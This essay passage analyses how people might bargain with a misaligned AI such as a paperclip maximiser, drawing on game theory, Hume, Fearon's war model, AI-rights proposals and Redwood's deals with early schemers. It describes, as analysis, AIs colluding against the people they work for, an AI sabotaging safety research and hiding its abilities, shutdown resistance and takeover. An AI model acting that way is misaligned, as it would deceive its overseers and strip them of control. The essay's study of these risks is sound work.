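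In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well language models can make such predictions. They showed models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model was right 88 per cent of the time when the strategies' names were hidden, and 84 per cent when every name in the code was scrambled. In a second experiment, models wrote programs to play against each other and could read the opponent's previous program. Models told to deceive put feints into their code, but did not score much better than their opponents.

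Those results are above three quarters, but they come from short programs. A mind is much harder to read, and nobody has a person's source code. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, notes that even the engineers who design today's AI systems often can't follow a system's thinking except through the text it writes while reasoning. An honest maximiser would have a reason to make itself readable, but a dishonest one would gain even more by looking readable while planning to cheat. Anyone who understood artificial minds well enough to tell the two apart might be able to build one that cared about people in the first place.

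Barasz and colleagues say their results do not yet mean that intelligent agents will cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma. They consider the perfectly reliable exchange of code artificial, and the proofs might take far too long to compute. Levine calls the result a proof of concept. He also warns that AIs able to read one another might collude against the people they work for. A maximiser that could make reliable deals with other AIs would have less need for deals with people.

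### Superrationality

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter thought that rational players could cooperate without reading each other's minds. In a 1983 column, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985), he compared the prisoner's dilemma to a division problem. A schoolgirl in New Hampshire and a schoolboy in California who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, though neither affects the other. Similarly, he argued, if reason gives an answer to the dilemma, every fully rational player will reach the same one. Since they will all make the same choice, and they do better if they all cooperate than if they all defect, cooperating must be rational. Hofstadter calls players superrational if they reason this way and count on each other to do so.

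The argument seems well suited to a maximiser, because Hofstadter tells his players to ignore guilt and morality and use reason alone. He tried the game on twenty friends by letter. Each sent one choice, which counted against all nineteen others. Two cooperators got $3 each, two defectors got $1 each, and a defector paired with a cooperator got $5 while the cooperator got nothing. Each player would have earned $57 if all had cooperated and $19 if all had defected. Fourteen defected and earned $43 each, and six cooperated and earned $15 each. One of the six had tossed a coin, and another didn't want a magazine to report that he had defected.

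Several defectors argued that defecting paid more whatever the others did, and one added that his choice could not affect anyone else's. Hofstadter replied that any logic that led them to defect would lead the others to defect too. But even on his view, a player facing his payoffs should cooperate only if there is more than a 71 per cent chance that the other player will make the same choice. Two of his friends picked at random would have made the same choice only 56 per cent of the time. In Yudkowsky's dilemma the chance has to be above 75 per cent, and the maximiser would presumably think much less like us than Hofstadter's friends thought like one another.

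The game theorist Ken Binmore, whom Barasz and colleagues quote, objects that a rational player must be able to deal with opponents who reason differently. He compares a player who can't to a bridge expert who usually loses but explains that he would have won if the others had played correctly.

Yudkowsky's condition for cooperating is narrower than Hofstadter's. He would cooperate if he thought the maximiser would take one box in Newcomb's problem with him as the predictor. In this puzzle, a predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects the player to take that box alone and leave a second one containing a thousand. Some players take only the closed box because they think a good predictor will have foreseen their choice. A maximiser that reasoned this way would cooperate because it expected Yudkowsky to predict its choice. He would have to be able to do so, but one reader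 objected that he can't just assume the maximiser makes decisions the way he does, and he doesn't have its code.

### When both sides want the same matter

Repeated play, contracts and readable code can help two sides keep a deal, but both sides must also have something to gain from it. The two countries with farmland and ore both gained because their values differed, so each cared little about what it gave up. People and a maximiser might trade like this for a while, perhaps swapping wire for medicine. But metal, energy and land are useful for almost any goal, and the maximiser never has enough of them.

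In Yudkowsky's example, people and the paperclip maximiser want the same substance, and one unit of it can either save a billion lives or make one paperclip. If both sides cooperate, they have four units between them, and each seizure destroys one. Cooperation therefore only saves the two units that mutual seizure would destroy. Any split that gives each side more than one unit is better for both than mutual seizure, but every extra unit for people means one paperclip fewer.

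The two sides still have to agree on a split. Barasz and colleagues admit that programs like theirs turn other games into bargaining problems but don't solve those problems. Fishermen who quarrel over a catch can fall back on a local idea of fairness. The maximiser has no such idea, though it might accept equal shares if it expected people to refuse anything less.

The sides could also try to reduce the damage from their conflicts. Levine describes work by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer on changing the rules of a game so that no side does worse, without anyone having to predict how the original game would have gone. For example, two sides that might go to war could agree to simulate the war on a computer and accept the result. The loser would need a reason to accept the result, which brings back the problem of enforcement.

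People might be satisfied once they had cured all four billion patients, and could then give the rest of the substance away. The maximiser would still want the four units that went to the patients, because they would have made four more paperclips. It would leave those units alone only if taking them would lose it more paperclips than it gained, which depends on how strong each side is.

### Neighbours who like paperclips

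Someone who loves paperclips could still be a good neighbour. In *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a human sect that arose in the 1960s in a society like ours ("Clippy" is a nickname for the maximiser). Its members are kind, cooperative and strictly law-abiding, but they mainly want to spend their money on making paperclips. They keep stacks of boxes in their backyards, and the richer ones own warehouses. Carlsmith doubts that a liberal society should see this as a problem, since people who collect stamps or listen to noise music are also free to do as they like at home as long as they harm nobody.

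The sect and its neighbours follow the same norms despite having different values, so strange goals alone don't prevent people from living together. But the sect's members respect other people's property even when melting it down would give them more paperclips, so they are not maximisers. A maximiser has only one final goal and can follow a rule only as a means to it. Carlsmith stresses that he isn't saying misaligned AIs (AIs with the wrong goals) would be like the sect.

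He uses the example to separate two fears about AI. The first is that AIs will kill people, steal from them or overthrow their governments. These acts would violate boundaries (the rules about what belongs to whom and what requires consent), and people may defend themselves with force. The second is that AIs will become so powerful that their values shape the future instead of ours. If the AIs respect everyone's boundaries, this is more like competition for resources, as when two countries race to settle empty land.

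To test the distinction, Carlsmith supposes that the sect becomes dominant by fair means. Its members are cleverer and more productive than other people, and everyone gains from trading with them. Eventually they control most of the future's resources. Everyone else keeps a secure and very ample home, but nearly everything beyond that goes into paperclips. Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, but he doesn't think it would justify violence in the way an invasion would. If different values were enough to justify violence, people could have peace only if they all wanted the same things.

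The distinction depends on who owns what, which Carlsmith admits is hard to settle. It isn't clear when something becomes someone's property, or whether a state may tax rich paperclip makers to help poor staple lovers. Some acts, such as torture, are also wrong even on one's own property. Human neighbours can argue about such questions with some shared sense of what is reasonable, but a maximiser would favour whichever answer gave it more metal.

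Carlsmith thinks people should be nicer than Clippy towards agents with different values, which means giving those agents' preferences some weight for their own sake. He wants us to be agents that aliens wouldn't fear if they learned they were about to create us. This includes not killing or enslaving other agents, treating them with respect, and helping them when that takes little sacrifice, but it doesn't mean adopting their goals. If someone woke up in a peaceful civilisation that made paperclips and contained no suffering, Carlsmith thinks they should mostly leave it alone, even if they were strong enough to turn its factories to something they liked better.

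This kind of niceness probably wouldn't change what a person should do in Yudkowsky's dilemma, where a little concern for the maximiser's wishes is weighed against a billion lives. It matters more when people can respect those wishes without giving up much. It also doesn't require people to cooperate with everyone, as PrudentBot's victims do. Carlsmith accepts that a liberal society needs force to defend itself against those who break its basic rules.

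Carlsmith doesn't claim that this ethic is settled, or that many other agents would converge on it. Yudkowsky thinks niceness is peculiar to humans, or at least to evolved creatures, and won't appear by default in AIs in any form we would like, and Carlsmith allows that he may be right. Carlsmith's argument is therefore mainly about how people should treat a maximiser, and gives little reason to expect the same treatment in return. He also admits that basic liberal norms may not be enough for a good future, since everyone could obey the law in a world without love or joy.

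Carlsmith also sees practical benefits in niceness, mostly when the parties have comparable power and would lose a lot by fighting. He thinks people and AIs with different values may be in that position at crucial stages of AI development. He is interested in arrangements that would give such AIs a share of power, and so a reason to work with people from the start. Even a maximiser could accept such an arrangement if it expected more paperclips from its share than from a fight.

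## When one side is much stronger than the other

An AI that could easily defeat people would have less reason to share power with them. Hume considered a similar case in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), but with people as the stronger side. He imagined creatures that live among us and can reason, but are too weak in body and mind to ever resist us or make us suffer for angering them.

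### Gentle treatment without justice

Hume thought that humanity would require us to give these creatures "gentle usage", but that we would owe them no justice. They could own nothing, because they would have to hand over whatever we wanted. For Hume, justice consists mainly of rules about property and promises, which people have reason to keep because society needs them. The rules are of no use to a side that loses nothing by breaking them. *Hume on Resentment* reads him as limiting society to rough equals, whose interests help to shape its conventions, so the weak creatures would have no say in the rules either.

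Zagorac, in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, calls the passage controversial, and many people would say that the helpless have the strongest claim to justice. Hume's examples suggest he knew how easily the strong could misuse the idea. He wrote that Europeans' superiority over Native Americans had tempted them to think they were in this position, and to drop every restraint of justice and even of humanity. He also thought that men everywhere were physically strong enough to subjugate women, but that women commonly broke up the men's alliance and won a share of their rights. So a weaker group can sometimes protect itself by finding allies on the stronger side.

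Hume also imagined people who could each survive and have children without anyone's help. He thought such a being would be incapable of justice, because holding back for the sake of others would not benefit it. An AI with its own mines, factories and power stations would be in much the same position, even if people could still do it some harm.

A century earlier, Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people are equal in the way that matters most, because even the weakest can kill the strongest by a trick or with the help of others. Nobody is safe, so everyone has reason to agree to peace and to set up a ruler who can enforce it. Hobbes accepted that someone with irresistible power would have no reason to join such an agreement and could simply rule. His argument gives that person no reason to treat the weak well, whereas Hume thought the strong should still be kind to them.

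People may be weaker than a powerful AI, and they would then depend on its compassion. A paperclip maximiser has none. An AI with some of the niceness that Carlsmith recommends to people might treat them gently, but they would still keep their homes only as long as it allowed them to.

### How much the weaker side can keep

Most cases fall between equality and helplessness. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon built a model that covers them. He asked why states ever fight, since both would do better to agree on the result in advance and avoid the losses of fighting. In his example, two people have $100 to divide. Either can start a fight that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 on average, so both prefer any split that gives each of them at least $31.

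The same reasoning applies to people and an AI that both want the same land, metal and energy. The whole stake has a value of 1. If they fight, the AI wins everything with probability *p*. Whoever wins, the AI loses *a* and people lose *h* from the fighting, measured as shares of the stake. A fight is then worth *p* − *a* to the AI and 1 − *p* − *h* to people. People will refuse any share smaller than 1 − *p* − *h*, and the AI will refuse to leave them more than 1 − *p* + *a*. The divisions between these limits, which both sides prefer to fighting, form the bargaining range.

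| AI's chance of winning | Cost to the AI | Cost to people | Share people can expect in peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0 to 0.02 |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 to 0.21 |

Even a maximiser that is almost certain to win prefers some peaceful divisions to a war. But in the second row it would leave people at most 2 per cent. They might get even less, because they could expect to lose more than they won by fighting and so would have to accept almost any offer, which is the "threat advantage" that worried Rawls.

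In the third row, the AI is just as likely to win, but people can get up to ten times as much because the AI would lose more by fighting. For example, a war might wreck factories that the AI needed. A weak side can therefore improve its position by making a fight more damaging to the stronger side, even when the weak side has almost no chance of winning.

Two per cent of all the metal in the solar system might still be plenty, but people may not be offered that much when the prize is so large. Fearon points out that the losses from war in his model are relative to what a state could win. Losing ten steelworks in a war would be serious for an AI that hoped to win a hundred, but trivial for one that hoped to win the planets. As the prize grows, *a* shrinks towards zero, and people can expect a share little larger than their chance of winning.

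The result depends on the stake being divisible and on neither side enjoying gambling for its own sake. A paperclip maximiser fits these assumptions well, since it would trade an even chance of a million paperclips for anything over half a million. Fearon thinks few disputes are truly indivisible, because the sides can add money or draw lots. Mafia bosses apparently shared out construction contracts by lottery to avoid a war. People are more likely than the maximiser to treat a stake as indivisible, since they hold some things sacred.

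The two sides may also disagree about *p*. Before Japan and Russia went to war in 1904, Japan knew much more than Russia about how well the Japanese army could fight. Russia's leaders thought Japan would not dare to attack and made no real concessions. Japan could not have convinced them by announcing that its army was good, and explaining its plans would have let Russia prepare for them. A powerful AI would have the same difficulty, because if it showed people exactly how it could defeat them, they would fix the weakness.

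### Promises from a side that is growing stronger

Fearon's other explanation for war applies even when both sides know everything about each other. He describes two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but would both rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can believably promise to leave the other alone. The prospect of meeting again kept the two merchants honest, but it doesn't help here because a dead gunslinger can't retaliate. Similarly, a maximiser that could destroy humanity in one attack wouldn't have to worry about retaliation.

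A similar problem arises when one side is gaining strength. Suppose people and an AI divide the stake again every year, and each year matters nine tenths as much to them as the year before. This year then accounts for a tenth of the total value, and all later years for the rest. The AI's chance of winning a war is 0.3 now and will be 0.8 from next year on, and a war would do 0.1 worth of damage to people.

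If people fight now by trying to shut the AI down for good, they can expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 of the total. If they wait, the AI can offer them everything this year, which is worth 0.1 of the total. But from next year it will demand as much as it can get without a war, leaving them 1 − 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.1 of each later year. Waiting is therefore worth at most 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 of the total, so people do better to fight.

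Both sides would prefer a permanent division that gave people 0.65 and the AI 0.35, since the AI can expect less than 0.3 from a war now. The AI might sincerely want to promise this, but both sides know it would gain by demanding more next year. This is a commitment problem, in which the sides cannot reach a deal that both prefer because one of them would later have reason to break it. In Fearon's model, neither side lies or changes its goals. The side that is becoming weaker attacks while it is still relatively strong because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it expects no later attack.

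In general, if the AI's chance of winning rises from *p*₁ to *p*₂ and each year counts *d* times as much as the last, people do better to fight now when

*d* × *p*₂ − *p*₁ > *h*(1 − *d*).

In the example, the left side is 0.42 and the right side is 0.01. If the AI's chance rose only from 0.3 to 0.33, the left side would be slightly below zero and people would do better to wait. Whether people should wait therefore depends heavily on how fast the AI's chance rises. Powell (2006) also finds that large, rapid shifts in power can make bargaining break down into war.

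Fearon sees something like this in 1914, when German leaders worried about Russia's growing army. Russia could have promised not to press its advantage in the Balkans, but nobody would have believed the promise would hold once Russia was strong. He thinks this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war, but not that it caused the First World War by itself.

The problem is worse when the two sides are bargaining over something that would make either of them stronger. In 1939 Stalin wanted Finland to give up some tiny islands that he seems to have considered necessary for defending Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they thought he would use the islands to press them for more, and the two countries went to war. Computer chips could create the same problem in a deal with an AI, because a maximiser that received chips as its share of a peaceful settlement could use them to become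 stronger and then ask for a larger share.

A rising power can sometimes reduce its rivals' reason to attack by giving up part of its new strength. European states that gained territory, for example, were once expected to let their rivals gain some too. An AI might similarly leave people in control of the factories that make its chips, but that would reassure them only as long as the AI could not take the factories or build its own.

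### Would a stronger AI still want to trade?

Economists have a more hopeful answer, called comparative advantage. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because the better one can't do everything at once. Suppose an AI can make 100 boxes or 1,000 loaves of bread in an hour, and a human packer can make 1 box or 2 loaves. The AI gives up 10 loaves for each box it makes, while the packer gives up only 2. If the AI buys her boxes for 5 loaves each, she earns 40 loaves in an eight-hour day instead of the 16 she could have baked. The AI also gains 40 loaves, because it would have given up 80 to make those 8 boxes.

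Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* applies this to radiologists. An AI could read thousands of scans in the computing time it would spend on the parts of their job that need human judgement. The article adds that comparative advantage does not determine how the two sides divide the gains. Any price between 2 and 10 loaves a box leaves both the AI and the packer better off than without trade, but at a price near 2 she might not earn enough to live on.

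*Comparative advantage and AI* points out that the theorem of comparative advantage shows only that both sides can do at least as well by trading as by leaving each other alone. One side might do better still by killing the other and taking what it has. If the packer's land could grow wheat for 1,000 loaves a day, the AI would gain far more by taking the land than the 40 loaves a day it gains from her boxes. Trade keeps her safe only if it is worth more to the AI than her land minus the resources it would need to remove her.

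Other contributors to the same discussion disagree about whether European colonists traded much with Native Americans. The colonists did trade furs for centuries, but they also took the land. Trade may have delayed this in places, but it did not prevent it.

People sometimes make the point more simply by saying that we don't trade with ants. Grace (2023) disagrees about the reason, arguing that we don't hire ants because we can't tell them what we want or what we would pay. Ants could do many jobs we would gladly pay for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes and the outsides of skyscrapers. A colony of a million ants eats about two kilograms of food a day, or about $3 worth of sugar. She estimates that for $5 a day such a colony could clear the crumbs from the floor of a small cafeteria, while human cleaners cost about $35 an hour.

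An AI could tell us both. Grace adds that even a creature with no useful skills can offer to get out of the way. If ants understood that they would get a plate of honey in the garden for leaving the kitchen, both they and we would be better off. People might likewise have something to offer an AI for longer than the comparison with ants suggests.

She admits that people may one day be less useful to an AI than ants could be to us, because ants can do things we can't, while an advanced AI might be able to do everything people do. People's offer to move out of the way would still be worth something then, but a maximiser would give up no more for it than the resources and risk involved in removing them by force. In the second row of the table, that brings people's share back to 2 per cent at most.

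### Giving AIs property and contracts

If people will have less to bargain with later, they might do better to set up ways of cooperating now. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving AIs the legal rights to own property, make contracts and sue people who harm them. They compare the situation without these rights to a prisoner's dilemma in which people and AIs each have reason to strike first. The rights are meant to let both sides gain so much from peaceful trade that neither would want to lose it.

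Suppose a maximiser could design medicines for a hospital in return for wire. If the maximiser has no rights, the hospital can take the design and keep the wire, so the maximiser has no reason to do its best work. If it can sue, the two can trade even if it has no conscience. They can also start with small orders, so that cheating gains little and loses all the later business. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* cites Salib and Goldstein for the view that an AI needs only about human-level ability to plan and pursue goals for such trade to be worth a lot.

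The proposal assumes that the AI gains more from continued trade than from an attack, and that the courts can enforce a judgment against it. Both may be true of an AI about as powerful as a large company, but property rights could help the AI grow stronger than that. A maximiser that invested its earnings in chips and robots might eventually need neither the hospital's wire nor the court's protection. People could tax its wealth or limit how many chips it owned, but these measures would have to work before the AI became strong enough to ignore them, and each would make its rights worth less to it.

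### Paying an AI to reveal itself

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, by Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris (2025), instead proposes making deals with misaligned AIs that are already plotting against their developers but are too weak to have a good chance of taking over. In the paper's fictional example, such an AI quietly sabotages safety research in 2028 but never tries to seize power because it expects to fail. Its more capable successor tries and succeeds.

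Stastny and his colleagues suggest paying the first AI to change sides. It would stop its sabotage, show how it had deceived people, and report security flaws it knew about. In return, the developer would give money to a foundation whose trustees represented the AI's interests. Most of the money would stay invested until people had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept its word. The AI could then spend it on anything harmless it wanted, perhaps including a warehouse of paperclips.

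The early AI may accept because its other options are poor. Newer models will soon replace it, and they may not share its goals. Suppose that without a deal it has a 1 per cent chance of controlling the future, its successor has a 30 per cent chance, and people have the remaining 69 per cent. With its help, people could cut the successor's chance to 10 per cent and raise their own to 90 per cent. If they promised the early AI a twentieth of whatever they ended up controlling, its expected share would rise from 1 per cent to 4.5 per cent, and people would still expect 85.5 per cent. Even an AI that always wanted more would accept if it thought the chance of payment was above about 22 per cent.

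Stastny and colleagues count an AI as "early" if its chance of gaining significant control of the future is at most roughly 1 per cent. They expect stronger AIs to refuse such offers unless the reward is enormous, although an AI satisfied with modest resources might accept at a later stage.

They consider making believable promises the main difficulty, for people as well as for the AI. The AI can't enforce a contract in court, and it may forget the negotiation while people remember everything it said. It also knows that developers often tell AIs false things in tests. But if the AI's payment depends on people staying in control, it has some reason to help them do so. Developers could also keep small promises to AIs now, so that later AIs have a record to judge them by.

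*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* warns that if AI progress is very fast, an AI might go almost directly from being so weak that people can control it without a deal to being so strong that nothing they can offer would satisfy it. There might be hardly any time in between when a deal was both useful and possible. The essay also points out that a company can't promise a share of humanity's future, because it doesn't own one. It recommends looking for deals that both sides can complete and check quickly, such as paying an AI to reveal abilities it has been hiding. These deals don't require long-term promises, but they achieve less. Knowing that one AI hid its abilities does not guarantee that people will act on the warning or that the next AI will behave better.

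### A social contract with AIs

Sekatskaya proposes a broader agreement, a "synthetic social contract", that would give AIs at least two basic rights. Deleting an AI would be a crime, and each AI would own its weights (the numbers, set by training, that make the system what it is) and the computing power it needs to exist. In her view, AIs would want to take over mainly because people can switch them off, so once the law protected them, a takeover would be a large and needless risk. AIs would pay taxes and answer to the law as people do, and each side would extend trust gradually as the other earned it.

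An AI might enter this contract and prepare to break it later. Sekatskaya hopes it would stay loyal because it had come to care about people, but she adds two reasons for loyalty that would apply even if it hadn't. Many AIs would exist at once, and each would want the contract to protect it from the others, so they would join with people to stop any AI that tried to take over. AIs would also depend on people for electricity, chips and spare parts, which a war would put at risk.

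These reasons assume that no single AI can defeat the rest and that AIs can't easily replace human workers. The first assumption resembles Hobbes's point that the weak can join together against the strong. But strong agents can also cooperate at the expense of the weak. Three equally strong AIs might agree never to attack one another and still divide up everything that belonged to people, since their agreement would only have to protect AIs. People would be safer if the AIs were rivals that needed human support, or if some of them cared about people for their own sake.

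Sekatskaya accepts that advanced AIs might eventually automate all physical work, but replies that war would still be a risk to them. In the bargaining model, that risk deters an AI only if it outweighs what the AI could gain by taking what people have. It might do very little to deter a paperclip maximiser, which wants to survive only so that it can make paperclips and would still want more metal if its survival were guaranteed. She doubts that real AIs would be like this, because they learn from human culture and would probably begin with a mixture of goals. If she is right, an AI might value a secure life among people enough to keep the contract.

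The contract also requires people to give up their power to switch AIs off. This may reassure an AI that only wants to be left alone, but it strengthens one that is waiting for a better moment to attack, and people may not be able to tell which kind they face. Extending the rights gradually would help only if an AI's early behaviour were good evidence of what it would do later. It would not be good evidence with a patient maximiser, which would behave perfectly until it no longer needed to.

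Sekatskaya thinks the alternatives to her contract are worse, though she does not claim that it guarantees peace. Her reasons are that no country can enforce a worldwide ban on superintelligence and no developer can control a superintelligence forever. A critic could accept both claims and still want to keep the off switch for as long as it works. People could use that time to make AIs easier to interpret, protect the infrastructure AIs depend on, and find out whether any of them would treat the weaker side gently without being forced to.
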